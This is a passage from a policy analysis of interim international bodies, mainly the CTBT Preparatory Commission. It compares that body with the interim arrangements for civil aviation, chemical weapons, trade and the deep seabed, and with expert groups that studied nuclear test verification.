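Some evidence suggests that holdouts join treaties that started without them. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America, nominally required every state in the region to ratify before it took effect, but let each state waive that condition. Within eight years it was in force for about three-quarters of the eligible states. Argentina, Brazil and Chile joined in 1994 and Cuba in 2002. John Redick, a scholar quoted by Koplow, thought the treaty had helped by defining a regional norm and making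 the outsiders look at odds with their neighbours.

That took 27 years for the first three. Argentina and Brazil had both returned to civilian rule in the meantime, which probably mattered more, but the treaty gave them something to join when their politics changed. Koplow makes a similar point about the 1963 test ban. If that treaty had required all 44 states on the later list, it would still not be in force, because China, France and others have never joined.

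A state that has signed the test ban treaty but not ratified it is already a full member of the interim Commission, whereas a state that stays out of a treaty in force for others has no vote in decisions under that treaty and no right to request inspections.

The plan's main difficulty is getting started. Koplow doubts that governments would undertake the work unless they were confident the United States would join. They have reason to be wary, because the 1994 law of the sea agreement accommodated American objections and the United States still did not join.

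### Carlson's options

John Carlson, a former head of Australia's nuclear safeguards office, compared eight possible measures in 2019. One of them, amending the treaty, faces the same obstacle Koplow found. The table lists the other seven. Carlson expects the fifth to increase pressure on holdouts if enough states take part. The other entries in the last column are inferences from what each measure would do.

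| Measure | Whom it would bind | What would change | Likely pressure on holdouts to ratify |
|---|---|---|---|
| New treaty with an easier rule for entry into force | States that join it | Full treaty among them | Lower at first, perhaps higher as membership grows |
| Waiver of the 44-state list | All ratifying states, by consensus | Full treaty among them | Lower at first, perhaps higher later |
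| Provisional application of the whole treaty | Ratifying states, by consensus | Full treaty among them for the time being | Uncertain |
| Binding Security Council ban on testing | Every state | Legal ban without the treaty's inspections | Lower, since holdouts would already be bound |
| Provisional application of the ban alone | Willing ratifying states | Legal ban without inspections or a council | Somewhat higher if many take part |
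| Unilateral declarations | Each state that makes one | Binding promise not to test | Little change, and a holdout might offer one instead |
| Joint political statements | Nobody directly | Slow support for a customary ban | Little change |

The waiver is the boldest of these. Carlson reasons that the 44-state rule gives each ratifying state a right to wait, which they could all agree to give up. If they then declared the treaty in force, elected the Executive Council and acted on that basis, "the law will follow the facts". Carlson sees a precedent in the Commission itself, which a meeting of signatories created by resolution when only Fiji had ratified. But it is a modest precedent for declaring the treaty in force, because that resolution set up an organization to prepare for the treaty and did not subject anyone to the ban.

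Carlson sees no realistic way to bring the whole treaty into effect. Any attempt would need consensus among the ratifying states to avoid splitting the membership, and it is hard to imagine those states going ahead without the United States, which pays for so much of the network.

Applying only the ban is easier because it needs no new institutions or money. Participants would only have to accept a legal duty not to test. For most of them this would change almost nothing, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty already forbids them nuclear weapons. Carlson therefore thought it important to include Britain, France and Russia, the three nuclear powers that had ratified by then. Russia, the participant that would have mattered most, has since withdrawn its ratification. Carlson also warned that if few states took part, critics would see this as a lack of commitment to the treaty.

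A state could make its moratorium legally binding by publicly declaring an intention to be bound. It could not then revoke the commitment at will, as it can an ordinary moratorium. Holdouts could make such declarations too, although Carlson would rather they ratified. Pakistan has shown some interest in obligations outside the treaty. Koplow notes that in 2016 it offered India a legally binding bilateral test ban. Such an agreement would reduce the danger of a test in South Asia, but it would also give both countries a new reason to say that the treaty was unnecessary.

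These plans would mostly bind states that nobody suspects of testing, as the dispute over Lop Nur illustrates. Under Johnson's, Koplow's or Carlson's versions of the full treaty, nobody could have demanded an inspection there unless China had agreed to take part. The Security Council could have banned Chinese tests, but only if China voted for the ban or abstained.

By late 2026 none of them had given the treaty legal force. The Commission's existence may have made supporters less eager for such a remedy, but the record contains simpler explanations: the need for consensus, American money and legal doubts.

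### Could the Commission decay instead?

An interim body might also fail to last, a danger Koplow calls "fatigue". Members tired of waiting could stop paying, equipment could wear out, and there might be no working verification system by the time the holdouts were ready to ratify.

Unpaid dues are an old problem. Koplow cites a 2007 count in which 42 of the Commission's fewer than 200 members had never paid their assessed contributions. Many small states owe very little, so payments from the large contributors matter far more. Johnson reported in 2003 that funding was becoming less secure, but noted that the United States had a reason to keep paying because American experts and contractors benefited from the Commission's work.

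So far there has been no collapse. The Commission's budget was $128 million in 2016, $132 million in 2018 and $139 million in 2025. That growth was well below inflation in both Europe and the United States, so the budget has shrunk in real terms. The network has grown slowly over roughly the same period, from 288 certified facilities when Koplow wrote in 2017 to 297 in March 2019 and 307 in July 2026. Money is not the only reason for the slow pace, because politics has blocked some of the missing stations.

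Tight funding limits what the Commission can do with the stations it has. In 2019 Carlson listed extra money to run the data centre around the clock as one way interested states could help. The inspection system was then about 70% ready, compared with 90% for the network. That gap is consistent with the United States having refused for some years to pay for inspection work.

The pressure has increased recently. In August 2026, as diplomats met in Vienna to discuss verification, a Brussels newspaper reported that funding problems threatened the monitoring effort.

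Entry into force would not necessarily secure long-term funding for the monitoring, although supporters of the test ban have argued that ratification is needed for this. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons enforces a treaty that has been in force since 1997, and its members have a legal duty to pay. Yet *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid. Its new head warned that it might have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria. This suggests that a government's willingness to pay matters more than the legal status of the body it funds.

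Interim status does leave the Commission more exposed to losing data. On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a Russian naval test range near Nyonoksa killed several people, including five nuclear engineers. Two days later two Russian radionuclide stations stopped sending data to Vienna, and two more stations stopped on 13 August. The Russian operators reported a technical failure, and the data later resumed. The secretariat could only ask for the missing data. If the treaty had been in force, Russia would have had a clear duty to supply it, and other members could have taken the interruption to the Executive Council.

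In a milder form of decay, the Commission would continue as an earthquake and tsunami service while its work on nuclear testing declined. Supporters' case for the treaty has shifted somewhat in this direction. The 2003 conference on entry into force spent much of its time on civilian uses of the data, and Krepon's article called the Commission's output "global services". But the Commission still spends most of its money on verification and rehearses inspections.

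## Interim bodies of other treaties

The test ban has had one interim body, one ratification rule and one group of holdouts, so its record cannot show which of them has kept the treaty out of force. Governments have set up interim bodies for other treaties, under different rules and with different results. The treaties on civil aviation and chemical weapons took effect within a few years. A planned trade organization was never created, and the rules for mining the deep seabed took effect only after governments had rewritten them.

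### Civil aviation, 1945 to 1947

Delegates from 52 countries finished the Convention on International Civil Aviation in Chicago in December 1944. They thought ratification might take up to three years, according to ICAO, the aviation agency the convention created. So they also drew up an Interim Agreement that set up a Provisional International Civil Aviation Organization (PICAO) in Canada, which operated from June 1945 until the convention took effect.

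PICAO drafted standards for airworthiness, radio, weather services, air traffic control and accident investigation, and held regional meetings on air routes. Its founding text described it as technical and advisory, but its members accepted some duties at once. Lawphil's online copy of that text, the *Interim Agreement on International Civil Aviation*, includes rules on customs airports, pilots' licences and help for aircraft in distress that closely follow the convention's own. A government could therefore have much of what the convention offered before ratifying it. If the substitution argument applied everywhere, governments should have been slow to ratify.

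The Convention on International Civil Aviation needed 26 ratifications, half the number of countries at the conference, so no single country could hold it up. The Interim Agreement also provided that the interim period could "in no event exceed three years" (UK Foreign Office, *Convention on International Civil Aviation*, 1953), so the Provisional International Civil Aviation Organization (PICAO) had to close by June 1948.

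PICAO's first assembly, held in Montreal in May and June 1946, argued over how to reach the 26 ratifications. Britain, New Zealand and several European countries still belonged to an older aviation treaty, the Paris Convention of 1919. According to the New Zealand Delegation's *Interim Assembly Provisional International Civil Aviation Organization* (1946), a shared date for depositing ratifications would let these countries take part in the permanent organization and sit on its Council. The United States wanted each country to ratify as soon as it could, whatever this meant for those still in the older treaty. PICAO adopted a resolution in which it urged members to ratify quickly, asked those that had not yet done so to deposit their ratifications together on 1 March 1947, and told them to report their progress in the meantime.

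Nine countries had ratified or acceded by the end of the assembly, and seven more did so over the next eight months. Then ten joined between 27 February and 5 March 1947, seven of them on 1 March. Spain was the 26th country to join, and the convention entered into force on 4 April.

PICAO shows an interim body's influence on ratification more directly than any other case. Its assembly chose a date and governments kept to it. But these governments already wanted the convention, so PICAO only had to coordinate them, not win over holdouts. The shared date may even have slowed some of them down, as the Americans feared.

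The time limit is harder to credit with bringing the convention into force. PICAO still had 14 months left when the convention took effect, and the New Zealand delegation didn't mention the limit when it explained to its parliament how long PICAO would last. The limit may have helped indirectly, since nobody could plan on keeping the provisional arrangement permanently.

The convention was also easier to ratify because it avoided the worst dispute, which was over which airlines could carry paying passengers between which countries. The United States insisted on broad rights for airlines to carry traffic between foreign countries, most others wanted more protection for their own airlines, and PICAO's committee spent nine months on a draft that satisfied neither side. If the convention had needed to settle this, reaching 26 ratifications would probably have taken much longer. The Soviet Union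 stayed out. PICAO's members kept a Council seat empty for it until 1946, then voted 20 to 18 to fill it.

According to ICAO's postal history, the change from the provisional organization (PICAO) to the permanent one was so smooth that the staff cut the P off a rubber stamp and kept using it.

### Chemical weapons, 1993 to 1997

The preparatory commission for the Chemical Weapons Convention most closely resembles the test ban's. Signatories created it on 13 January 1993, the day the convention opened for signature, and it met in The Hague. The commission's *Final Report* (1997) lists 162 member states, which took every decision by consensus. They worked out inspection procedures, equipment, training and the rules of the future Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

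The convention would enter into force 180 days after any 65 countries had ratified it. The commission kept its secretariat to 123 posts until the 65th ratification, which allowed it to add another 106. In January 1997, 148 trainee inspectors began their courses. Governments thus put off much of the hiring until they knew that the convention would take effect. The Vienna Commission, by contrast, has built most of its network without knowing when its treaty will enter into force.

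Hungary supplied the 65th ratification on 31 October 1996, which meant the Chemical Weapons Convention would enter into force six months later. Neither the United States nor Russia had ratified, though they were the only countries that openly possessed chemical weapons, as Disarmament Diplomacy's *Chemical Weapons Convention to enter into force in April 1997* (1996) noted. Under a rule like the test ban's, either could have stopped the convention from entering into force. Instead, they could only decide whether to join from the start.

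Ratifications of the Chemical Weapons Convention sped up as its entry into force approached, according to the dates in OPCW's *States Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention as at 16 June 2018* (2018). The first 65 ratifications took 45 months, or about 1.4 a month. Another 22 followed in the 180 days before entry into force, 13 of them between 23 and 28 April 1997. By the end of that year, 19 more countries had joined.

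### Did governments fear missing posts and decisions?

Countries that missed the ratification deadline could not take part in the OPCW's governing bodies or provide inspectors and staff, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Senate Action on Chemical Treaty Puts Pressure on Russian Duma*. Supporters in Washington used this to argue for ratification. The Federation of American Scientists' *CWC Fact #1* warned that the United States would lose its ability to oversee the convention's first months of operation, and noted that Americans were then heading divisions responsible for monitoring. Spring (1997) called the deadline artificial in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation.

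The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April, after considering it for 41 months. The deadline probably explains why the vote came that week, but it explains less well why so many senators voted yes. Leklem's *Senate Gives Advice and Consent; U.S. Becomes Original CWC Party* reports the reasons given by Trent Lott, the Republican leader whose support was crucial. Lott cited the credibility of two presidents who had committed the country to the convention, the advice of senior military commanders, and some "marginal" gains in information. President Clinton had also promised in writing to consider withdrawing if other members abused the articles on sharing chemical technology, and neither this promise nor Lott's reasons concerned jobs in The Hague.

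Money was another motive. A speech in Congress published by govinfo, the US government's document service, quotes a letter from 53 chemical company executives who expected to lose hundreds of millions of dollars in foreign sales if the Senate did not approve the convention. No comparable industry stands to lose exports if the United States stays out of the test ban.

The Senate debate also bears on the argument that better monitoring wins over doubters. According to the Acronym Institute, Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, told senators he would have supported a convention that was verifiable and covered those most likely to use chemical weapons. Opponents proposed a condition that intelligence agencies must first be highly confident of detecting violations involving as little as one ton of chemical agent. The administration said it could not meet this condition, and the Senate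 removed it. Enough Republicans accepted imperfect detection of chemical weapons violations, but not enough did so for nuclear tests two years later.

Russia and Iran are better evidence for the fear of exclusion. Ambassadors from both countries had chaired the preparatory commission, which made no distinction between states that had ratified and states that had only signed. That changed on 29 April 1997. The Russian Duma had just postponed ratification until the autumn but had asked for Russia to be represented in the OPCW's executive bodies, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Duma Puts Off Ratification of Chemical Weapons Ban*. At the first conference of members in May, Russia, Iran and Pakistan sought the right to speak in all meetings. *Setting Up the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (Kelle 1997) reports that they failed despite China's support. The United States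 led a group of members that wanted a visible difference between members and non-members. Signatories got only a "reasonable opportunity to express their views" in later consultations.

The members called a second conference for 1 to 5 December. Pakistan ratified on 28 October, Iran on 3 November and Russia on 5 November. The Arms Control Association's *CWC Parties Hold 2nd Conference; Membership Reaches 106 States* says that Russia and Iran acted partly so that they could take part formally. A ratification took effect after 30 days, so Pakistan was a full member for the whole conference, while Russia could vote only on the last day. Russia had a direct interest in the agenda, which included how much a state should pay for inspections on its territory. It also had to wait for a seat on the Executive Council, possibly until May 1998, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia and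 Iran Join CWC; Membership Total Reaches 104*.

Even here, Russia had reasons to ratify besides avoiding exclusion. The State Duma had blamed the delay on the cost of destroying Russia's weapons during an economic crisis. RFE/RL (1997) reported that before the October vote, a deputy foreign minister told Duma members that staying out could bring sanctions on Russia's chemical industry and that foreign countries would help to pay. Exclusion also does not persuade every state to ratify. Israel signed on the first day and had still not ratified in 2018.

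The fear of missing decisions probably brought some ratifications forward by months, most clearly Russia's. That fear came from the closure of the preparatory commission rather than from the commission itself, which had treated everyone alike. On a known date, the convention replaced it with a body that outsiders could not run, and members then refused to reduce the difference between themselves and outsiders.

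### Trade, 1948 to 1995

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) is the usual example of a stopgap that lasted. In 1946 governments began work on a charter for an International Trade Organization (ITO), which would deal with trade, employment, investment, commodity prices and cartels. Before the charter was finished, 23 of them agreed on tariff cuts in Geneva and wrote them into the GATT in October 1947. They did not want to wait for the charter, partly because the American president's authority to cut tariffs without a new act of Congress would expire in mid-1948. Eight countries, including the United States and Britain, began applying the GATT provisionally on 1 January 1948.

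Strictly speaking, the GATT was a case of provisional application, since the participants had legal obligations to one another from the first day. But the terms were loose. A country could leave on 60 days' notice, and it could keep older laws that conflicted with many of the rules. The ITO also had a preparatory body, an Interim Commission, whose small staff ended up serving the GATT.

In March 1948, 53 countries signed the ITO charter in Havana. It needed ratification by a majority of them, or by any 20 if a year passed without that majority. Most governments waited to see what the United States would do, although no country had a legal veto. Congress never voted on the charter, and the project ended in December 1950 when the Truman administration announced that it would stop asking for approval.

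The order of events is consistent with substitution. By the time Congress considered the charter, American exporters already had the tariff cuts, and a president could negotiate more under ordinary trade laws. The charter's supporters had lost their most concrete argument for it, much as the test ban's American supporters later did.

Yet opponents objected mainly to the charter itself. Protectionists disliked giving an international body any say over American trade. Business groups that favoured freer trade thought the charter had too many exceptions and protected foreign investment poorly. Neither objection depended on the GATT. Congress did not treat the GATT as a preferred alternative either. During the 1950s it wrote into trade laws that passing them implied neither approval nor disapproval of the agreement. Without the GATT, the most likely result in 1950 would have been no organization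 and fewer tariff cuts.

The GATT therefore seems more likely to have filled the gap left by the charter's defeat than to have caused it, though it may have made the defeat easier to accept. Its later history is stronger evidence that an interim arrangement can become entrenched. Governments tried in 1955 to give it a proper organization, but Congress did not approve that either. Governments continued to hold rounds of tariff negotiations under an agreement that was still formally provisional.

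The World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced this arrangement in 1995, after 47 years. By then the GATT had given governments habits, case law and a secretariat to build on, so in the long run it also advanced a binding organization, though not the ITO. Governments ended the old agreement a year after the WTO began, so a country that stayed out of the WTO would have lost the rights it already had.

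### The deep seabed, 1983 to 1994

Part XI of the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea puts mining on the ocean floor beyond any country's jurisdiction under an International Seabed Authority. The United States voted against the convention because Part XI would have made mining companies share technology, limited their output and given Washington no assured influence over decisions. Britain and West Germany did not sign the convention either.

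A preparatory commission began work in 1983. It drafted a mining code and the internal rules of the Authority, and prepared for a new tribunal on the law of the sea. Unlike the other preparatory commissions, it could also grant something of value. State agencies or companies that it registered as "pioneer investors" received the exclusive right to explore an area of seabed. In 1987 it registered investors from India, France, Japan and the Soviet Union, none of which had ratified the treaty.

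The convention would take effect a year after its 60th ratification, which came in November 1993. Nearly all of the ratifications came from developing countries. No country could block entry into force, but the industrial countries could deprive the Authority of their money, technology and most of the companies able to mine.

The commission could not solve this problem, because its job was to carry out Part XI as written. The solution came from separate talks that the UN Secretary-General opened in 1990. They produced an agreement in July 1994, four months before the convention was due to take effect. The agreement dropped compulsory technology transfer and the production limits, and reserved a seat on the Authority's Council for the United States if it joined. Koplow stresses how unusual this was, since dozens of countries had already ratified the text that the agreement changed. Germany,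 Italy, France, Japan, China, Russia and Britain all joined the convention between October 1994 and July 1997, but the United States still has not joined.

Governments may have delayed ratifying partly because they already had some of the treaty's benefits. France, Japan and the Soviet Union held exclusive exploration areas for years without ratifying, as the substitution argument would predict. But a pioneer investor could not start mining unless its government joined the treaty, and few wanted to start because metal prices were low. The same governments joined soon after the mining rules changed, which suggests that the rules had been the obstacle.

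It is equally hard to credit the commission with the result. It kept governments talking and showed them in detail how the original rules would work, and this may have helped persuade developing countries that the rules were impractical. The end of the Cold War and the poor prospects for mining probably contributed more to the outcome. The treaty's approaching entry into force also gave both sides a reason to settle, because neither wanted an Authority that the main mining countries ignored.

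### What best explains the outcomes?

The table compares the four cases with the test ban. "Time to entry into force" is counted from the date the treaty was signed or opened for signature.

| Interim arrangement | Ratifications needed | Could one state block? | Fixed time limit | Leading powers | Time to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PICAO, 1945–1947 | 26 | No | Three years | United States and Britain in favour, Soviet Union absent | 2 years 4 months |
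| Chemical weapons commission, 1993–1997 | 65 | No | None | American and Russian governments in favour, legislatures slow | 4 years 3 months |
| GATT, 1948–1995 | For the ITO, a majority of signatories, or 20 after a year | No | None | United States gave up the charter in 1950 | Never for the ITO; the WTO followed in 1995 |
| Seabed commission, 1983–1994 | 60 | No | None | United States and other industrial countries against the mining rules | 11 years 11 months, with new mining rules |
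| CTBT Commission, since 1996 | 44 named states | Yes, any of the 44 | None | United States and China have not ratified, Russia withdrew | Not in force after 30 years |

The attitude of the leading powers matches these outcomes best. The two treaties that took effect quickly had American support, and the ITO failed when it lost that support. Most industrial countries accepted the law of the sea convention only after receiving a concession. Three of the five recognized nuclear powers have not ratified the test ban treaty.

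This explanation is somewhat circular, however, because a leading power's attitude partly depends on the other factors. American ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention was uncertain until a few weeks before the vote, and the treaty's entry-into-force date, set by the ratifications of 65 other countries, helped to decide it. If the Senate had waited and then refused, the table would list the same government as a holdout.

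The ratification rule affects how a hesitant government weighs its decision. If a treaty needs only a set number of ratifications, the government has to consider that the treaty will operate without it. Under the test ban's rule, it knows that the treaty cannot enter into force until it agrees. By July 2001 the test ban had 76 ratifications, so under the chemical convention's rule it would have been in force by the start of 2002. This assumes that governments would have behaved the same way under a different rule, which is doubtful for Russia, Britain and France because all three had pressed for a strict rule during the negotiations.

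A low threshold for entry into force is not enough either. The ITO needed only 20 ratifications after the first year but fell far short, because other countries saw no point in a trade organization without the largest economy. A test ban without the United States and China might have had the same weakness. The law of the sea convention, however, took effect without the United States and still attracted most of the other industrial countries.

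Time limits explain the least about these outcomes. Only PICAO had one, which it never came close to reaching. The chemical and seabed commissions had none and closed because their treaties took effect. The GATT also had none and lasted 47 years, but as far as anyone can tell, a limit in 1950 would have ended the tariff agreement without producing the ITO.

An interim body's usefulness does not consistently affect whether a permanent one replaces it. PICAO was useful from the start but disappeared within two years, while the GATT was also useful and stayed. The difference may lie in what happened to their benefits when a permanent body was due to take over. PICAO's benefits passed intact to its successor, and governments that wanted to help run the new body had to ratify. The GATT's benefits remained available after the ITO failed, so governments did not have to choose between the GATT and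 a permanent organization until 1995.

Five cases are too few to show which factor was the cause. Four factors, each present or absent, can combine in 16 ways, and the table covers only a few of them. No case pairs the test ban's strict rule with willing leading powers, or a time limit with unwilling ones, so the effects of the rule and the time limit cannot be separated from the effect of the powers' willingness. Differences between the treaties' subjects may also matter more than anything in the table. A country that stays outside an aviation or trade agreement loses business every day, whereas a nuclear power that stays outside the test ban keeps a military option.

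The governments also chose the rules for entry into force. They may have accepted a low number of ratifications for civil aviation because they already agreed on the substance, and insisted on 44 named states for nuclear testing because they distrusted one another. In that case, distrust would explain both the 44-state rule and the delay. Nobody can observe, also, what would have happened to the Chemical Weapons Convention without its preparatory commission, or to the ITO charter in Congress if GATT had not been in operation.

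## Technical bodies that began before any treaty was drafted

Unlike a preparatory commission, a technical body set up before a treaty is drafted cannot delay ratification, because there is no signed treaty to ratify. The risk is that governments send experts to study how to detect nuclear tests or dismantle warheads instead of sending diplomats to negotiate.

Delayed negotiation is harder to detect than delayed ratification. The public can see which nine of the 44 required ratifications the CTBT still lacks, but no one keeps a similar list of negotiations that governments never started. The best available evidence of such delay is what a government said about a treaty while the experts were working and what it did after they reported.

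If only ratification is delayed, a later government can still ratify the agreed text, as Indonesia did after 15 years. But a more willing government that inherits a delayed negotiation has to start talks from the beginning, although earlier expert work may help it finish sooner.

### The Conference of Experts, 1958

In the 1950s the Soviet Union wanted governments to stop nuclear testing before setting up controls, while the United States wanted controls first. On 31 March 1958 the Soviets announced that they were halting their tests. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, this put the American government under great political pressure.

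Eight days later President Eisenhower proposed that scientists meet to study how to detect tests. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, at first refused because he saw a test ban as a political matter. Eisenhower then called such studies "necessary preliminaries" to carrying out political decisions, and Khrushchev accepted. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, explain that the Soviets took this to mean a treaty would follow, while the Americans meant only to find out whether one was feasible.

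Scientists from eight countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. According to Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, published by the CIA, the Soviets spent the first two days trying to get a promise that testing would stop if the conference succeeded. The Western delegation insisted on a purely technical agenda, and the Soviets gave way.

The experts found explosions in the air and the oceans fairly easy to detect. Underground explosions were much harder, and only one had been fully contained so far, an American test of 1.7 kilotons in September 1957. Western scientists calculated that identifying one-kiloton explosions would take about 650 monitoring posts, while the Soviets proposed 100 to 110. They settled on a British design with 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships. It was meant to distinguish 90% of earthquakes from explosions at five kilotons and above. Estimates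 of how many events would remain unexplained ranged from 20 to 100 a year.

The scientists persuaded one another on some points. Three Western scientists worked overnight on data from more than 200 measurements and showed that sound waves would reveal explosions only at much shorter distances than the Soviets had calculated. The Soviets accepted the result. They also agreed to sampling flights over their territory with foreign observers on board, despite their fear of spying. But the conference did not settle who would decide on inspections. The West wanted every suspicious event inspected, while the Soviets wanted a commission in which each member had a veto.

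Negotiations followed almost at once. On 22 August, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a ban based on the experts' report and to suspend American tests for a year (Eisenhower 1958, *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*). The report gave him a technical basis for a step he was already under pressure to take. Talks began on 31 October, and the three nuclear powers then stopped testing for nearly three years.

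### The dispute over inspections

In January 1959 the Americans told the Soviets that new test data showed the experts' findings were too optimistic. They said the agreed network could reliably identify explosions only if they were about 20 kilotons or larger, rather than five. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year might look like five-kiloton explosions. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that testing in a large cavity, known as decoupling, could reduce the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. An American review panel thought the reduction was more likely to be a factor of ten.

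A second group of scientists met in late 1959 to examine the new data. Barth (1998), in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, notes that they disagreed along national lines about instruments, theories and data. For example, the Americans averaged readings from every station, while the Soviets wanted to leave out stations roughly 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres from an explosion, where the Earth's structure weakens the seismic waves. The American method made detection look harder than the Soviet method did, which suited each government's position. The scientists could not agree on joint conclusions, so each of the three delegations attached its own.

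By then the governments were bargaining over how many inspections a year to allow on Soviet territory. The table gives their positions as Richards and Zavales record them, except for the last row, which comes from *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article about verifying limits on AI.

| Date | American position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | About 20 | No number |
| March 1961 | 20 | 3 |
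| August 1962 | Fewer than the 12 to 20 proposed before | None |
| Winter 1962–63 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 3 |
| Early 1963 | 7 | 3 |

American officials based the 1960 figure on a rule that inspecting about 30% of unexplained events would deter cheating. By August 1962 better earthquake records had cut their estimate of such events in the Soviet Union to 10 to 15 a year, and 30% of that is three to five inspections. The Soviet offer of three therefore nearly met the Americans' own standard. The comparison is rough because the later proposal, unlike the 1960 one, covered smaller underground explosions and so would have produced more events to check. Still, it suggests that the last part of the gap had little to do with seismology. Daley likewise describes both final numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept.

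Richards and Zavales think the full ban would have lacked enough support in the US Senate even if the two sides had compromised on the number of inspections. In July 1963 Khrushchev agreed to a treaty that did not ban underground tests and required no inspections. More than 1,500 underground tests followed over the next three decades.

Most of the pessimism of 1959 proved wrong. Romney had estimated that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s seismologists knew the number was close to zero. Richards and Zavales conclude that the network proposed in 1958 would have performed about ten times better than the United States required in 1963. The scientists had data from too few explosions to know this at the time. But they kept revising their estimates during the negotiations, and opponents of a ban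 could cite new doubts after each revision.

### The Group of Scientific Experts, from 1976

Sweden formally proposed a standing group on seismic monitoring to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, then the Geneva negotiating forum. Console's *The GSE Story* dates the decision to create the group to 22 July 1976. The Group of Scientific Experts, as it was called, designed an international exchange of seismic data. It did not displace diplomacy, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks on a full ban on nuclear tests in 1977.

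Those talks ended without a treaty in 1980, and the Reagan administration then gave up a full ban as a policy goal. Writing in UNIDIR's journal, Nancy Gallagher credits the experts with keeping the issue on the agenda. The experts used the World Meteorological Organization's communications system to show how a global seismic network could work.

In April 1982 the Committee on Disarmament in Geneva created a separate working group on a test ban, but limited it to discussing verification and compliance. The committee's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group on a Nuclear Test Ban* (1982) records ten meetings that August and September, at which delegates could not agree on a programme of work. Two nuclear powers, China and France, refused to take part.

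The limited mandate suited governments that did not want to negotiate a ban. Two of the three participants in the earlier talks, evidently the United States and Britain, argued that nobody could judge a monitoring system until governments had settled its features, and that no such system existed yet. Other delegates answered that the Group of Scientific Experts had already specified the features in detail. The two governments also argued that each state had to decide for itself, on political grounds, whether verification was adequate. Together, these arguments meant that the experts could never finish. They had to know how well the system would work before governments had settled its features, and even a good result would not oblige any government to negotiate.

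Some delegates warned at the time that verification could become "a smoke-screen to cover up the lack of political will", and objected to technical work that went on indefinitely to take account of every scientific advance. Ten years earlier, before the expert group existed, the UN Secretary-General had told the forum that "only a political decision is now necessary".

Governments that wanted a ban accepted the mandate too, because it was the most they could get. One delegate told the Committee on Disarmament in April that the wording allowed some flexibility in interpretation. In August another told the Committee that the mandate was too narrow, and that many in the room agreed.

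The working group probably did not keep real negotiations from starting. *In Pursuit of a Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Schmalberger, 1991), a guide to the forum's debates, covers test-ban committees in 1982 and 1983 and again from 1990. In the years between, governments could not agree on a mandate, so there was no committee to substitute for negotiations, yet negotiations still did not start.

The seismologists kept working through these years. When governments agreed to negotiate, they instructed the negotiators, in a mandate quoted by the Acronym Institute, to take the expert group's work into account. Talks began in January 1994 and produced the CTBT in under three years. Daley cites the group as evidence that shared testing can come before political agreement, but adds that its work took two decades.

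### Measuring each other's explosions in 1988

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974. It limited their underground tests to 150 kilotons, but neither ratified it for 16 years. The Reagan administration said it could not verify the limit well enough and that the Soviets had probably exceeded it.

Part of the problem was geology. Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield from its magnitude, and the same explosion produces a stronger signal in some places than in others. Richards and Zavales give these formulas, where m is the magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons:

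- Nevada test site: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y
- Main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

The second formula gives a 150-kiloton Soviet test a magnitude of about 6.1. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to that signal would estimate about 470 kilotons, so a legal test would look like a gross violation. American analysts did correct for the difference but disagreed about how large the correction should be.

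In August and September 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union held the Joint Verification Experiment. Each invited the other's scientists to its test site to measure a nuclear explosion, using seismic instruments and a cable buried close to the device. The experiment helped bring the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed in 1974, into force in December 1990, after the two governments signed new verification rules for it that June.

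Gallagher writes that the 1974 agreement and a companion treaty on peaceful explosions banned only tests that neither superpower still wanted. Campaigners for a full ban accused the American government of perfecting the verification of a weak treaty to avoid negotiating a strong one. Schmalberger, in a guide completed two months after the 1974 treaty took effect, likewise writes that verification can offer "a possibility to hide a lack of political will".

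The timing supports the charge. In 1987 the House of Representatives voted to suspend money for testing, though the Senate did not agree. That September the two superpowers decided to settle the verification of the 1974 treaty first and then negotiate further limits, with the final aim of ending all testing. They settled verification in 1990. At that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, however, the United States and Britain refused to reaffirm the goal of a full ban, and the conference failed over the issue.

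But the Reagan and Bush administrations wanted to keep testing for military reasons, and would probably have refused a full ban even without the experiment. The experiment gave them something to show Congress and other governments while testing continued.

Similar technical work could also serve the opposite purpose. In the mid-1980s Mikhail Gorbachev let an American non-governmental organization place seismic stations near the main Soviet test site. According to Gallagher, he did this as part of a public campaign to win over Congress, the American public and NATO countries.

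### Biological weapons, 1992 to 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975 but does not provide for inspections. Several European governments wanted a binding verification system, while the United States doubted that anyone could verify the ban effectively. In 1991 the convention's members compromised by asking government experts to examine possible verification measures from a scientific and technical standpoint. When the experts began, the convention was in force, but there was no text for a verification system.

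The experts met four times in 1992 and 1993 and assessed 21 measures, including satellite surveillance, government declarations and on-site inspections. They concluded that no single measure would be enough, but that some combinations could increase confidence in compliance. The members had agreed beforehand that a majority could call a conference to consider the report. That conference met in September 1994 and set up a group to negotiate a binding protocol.

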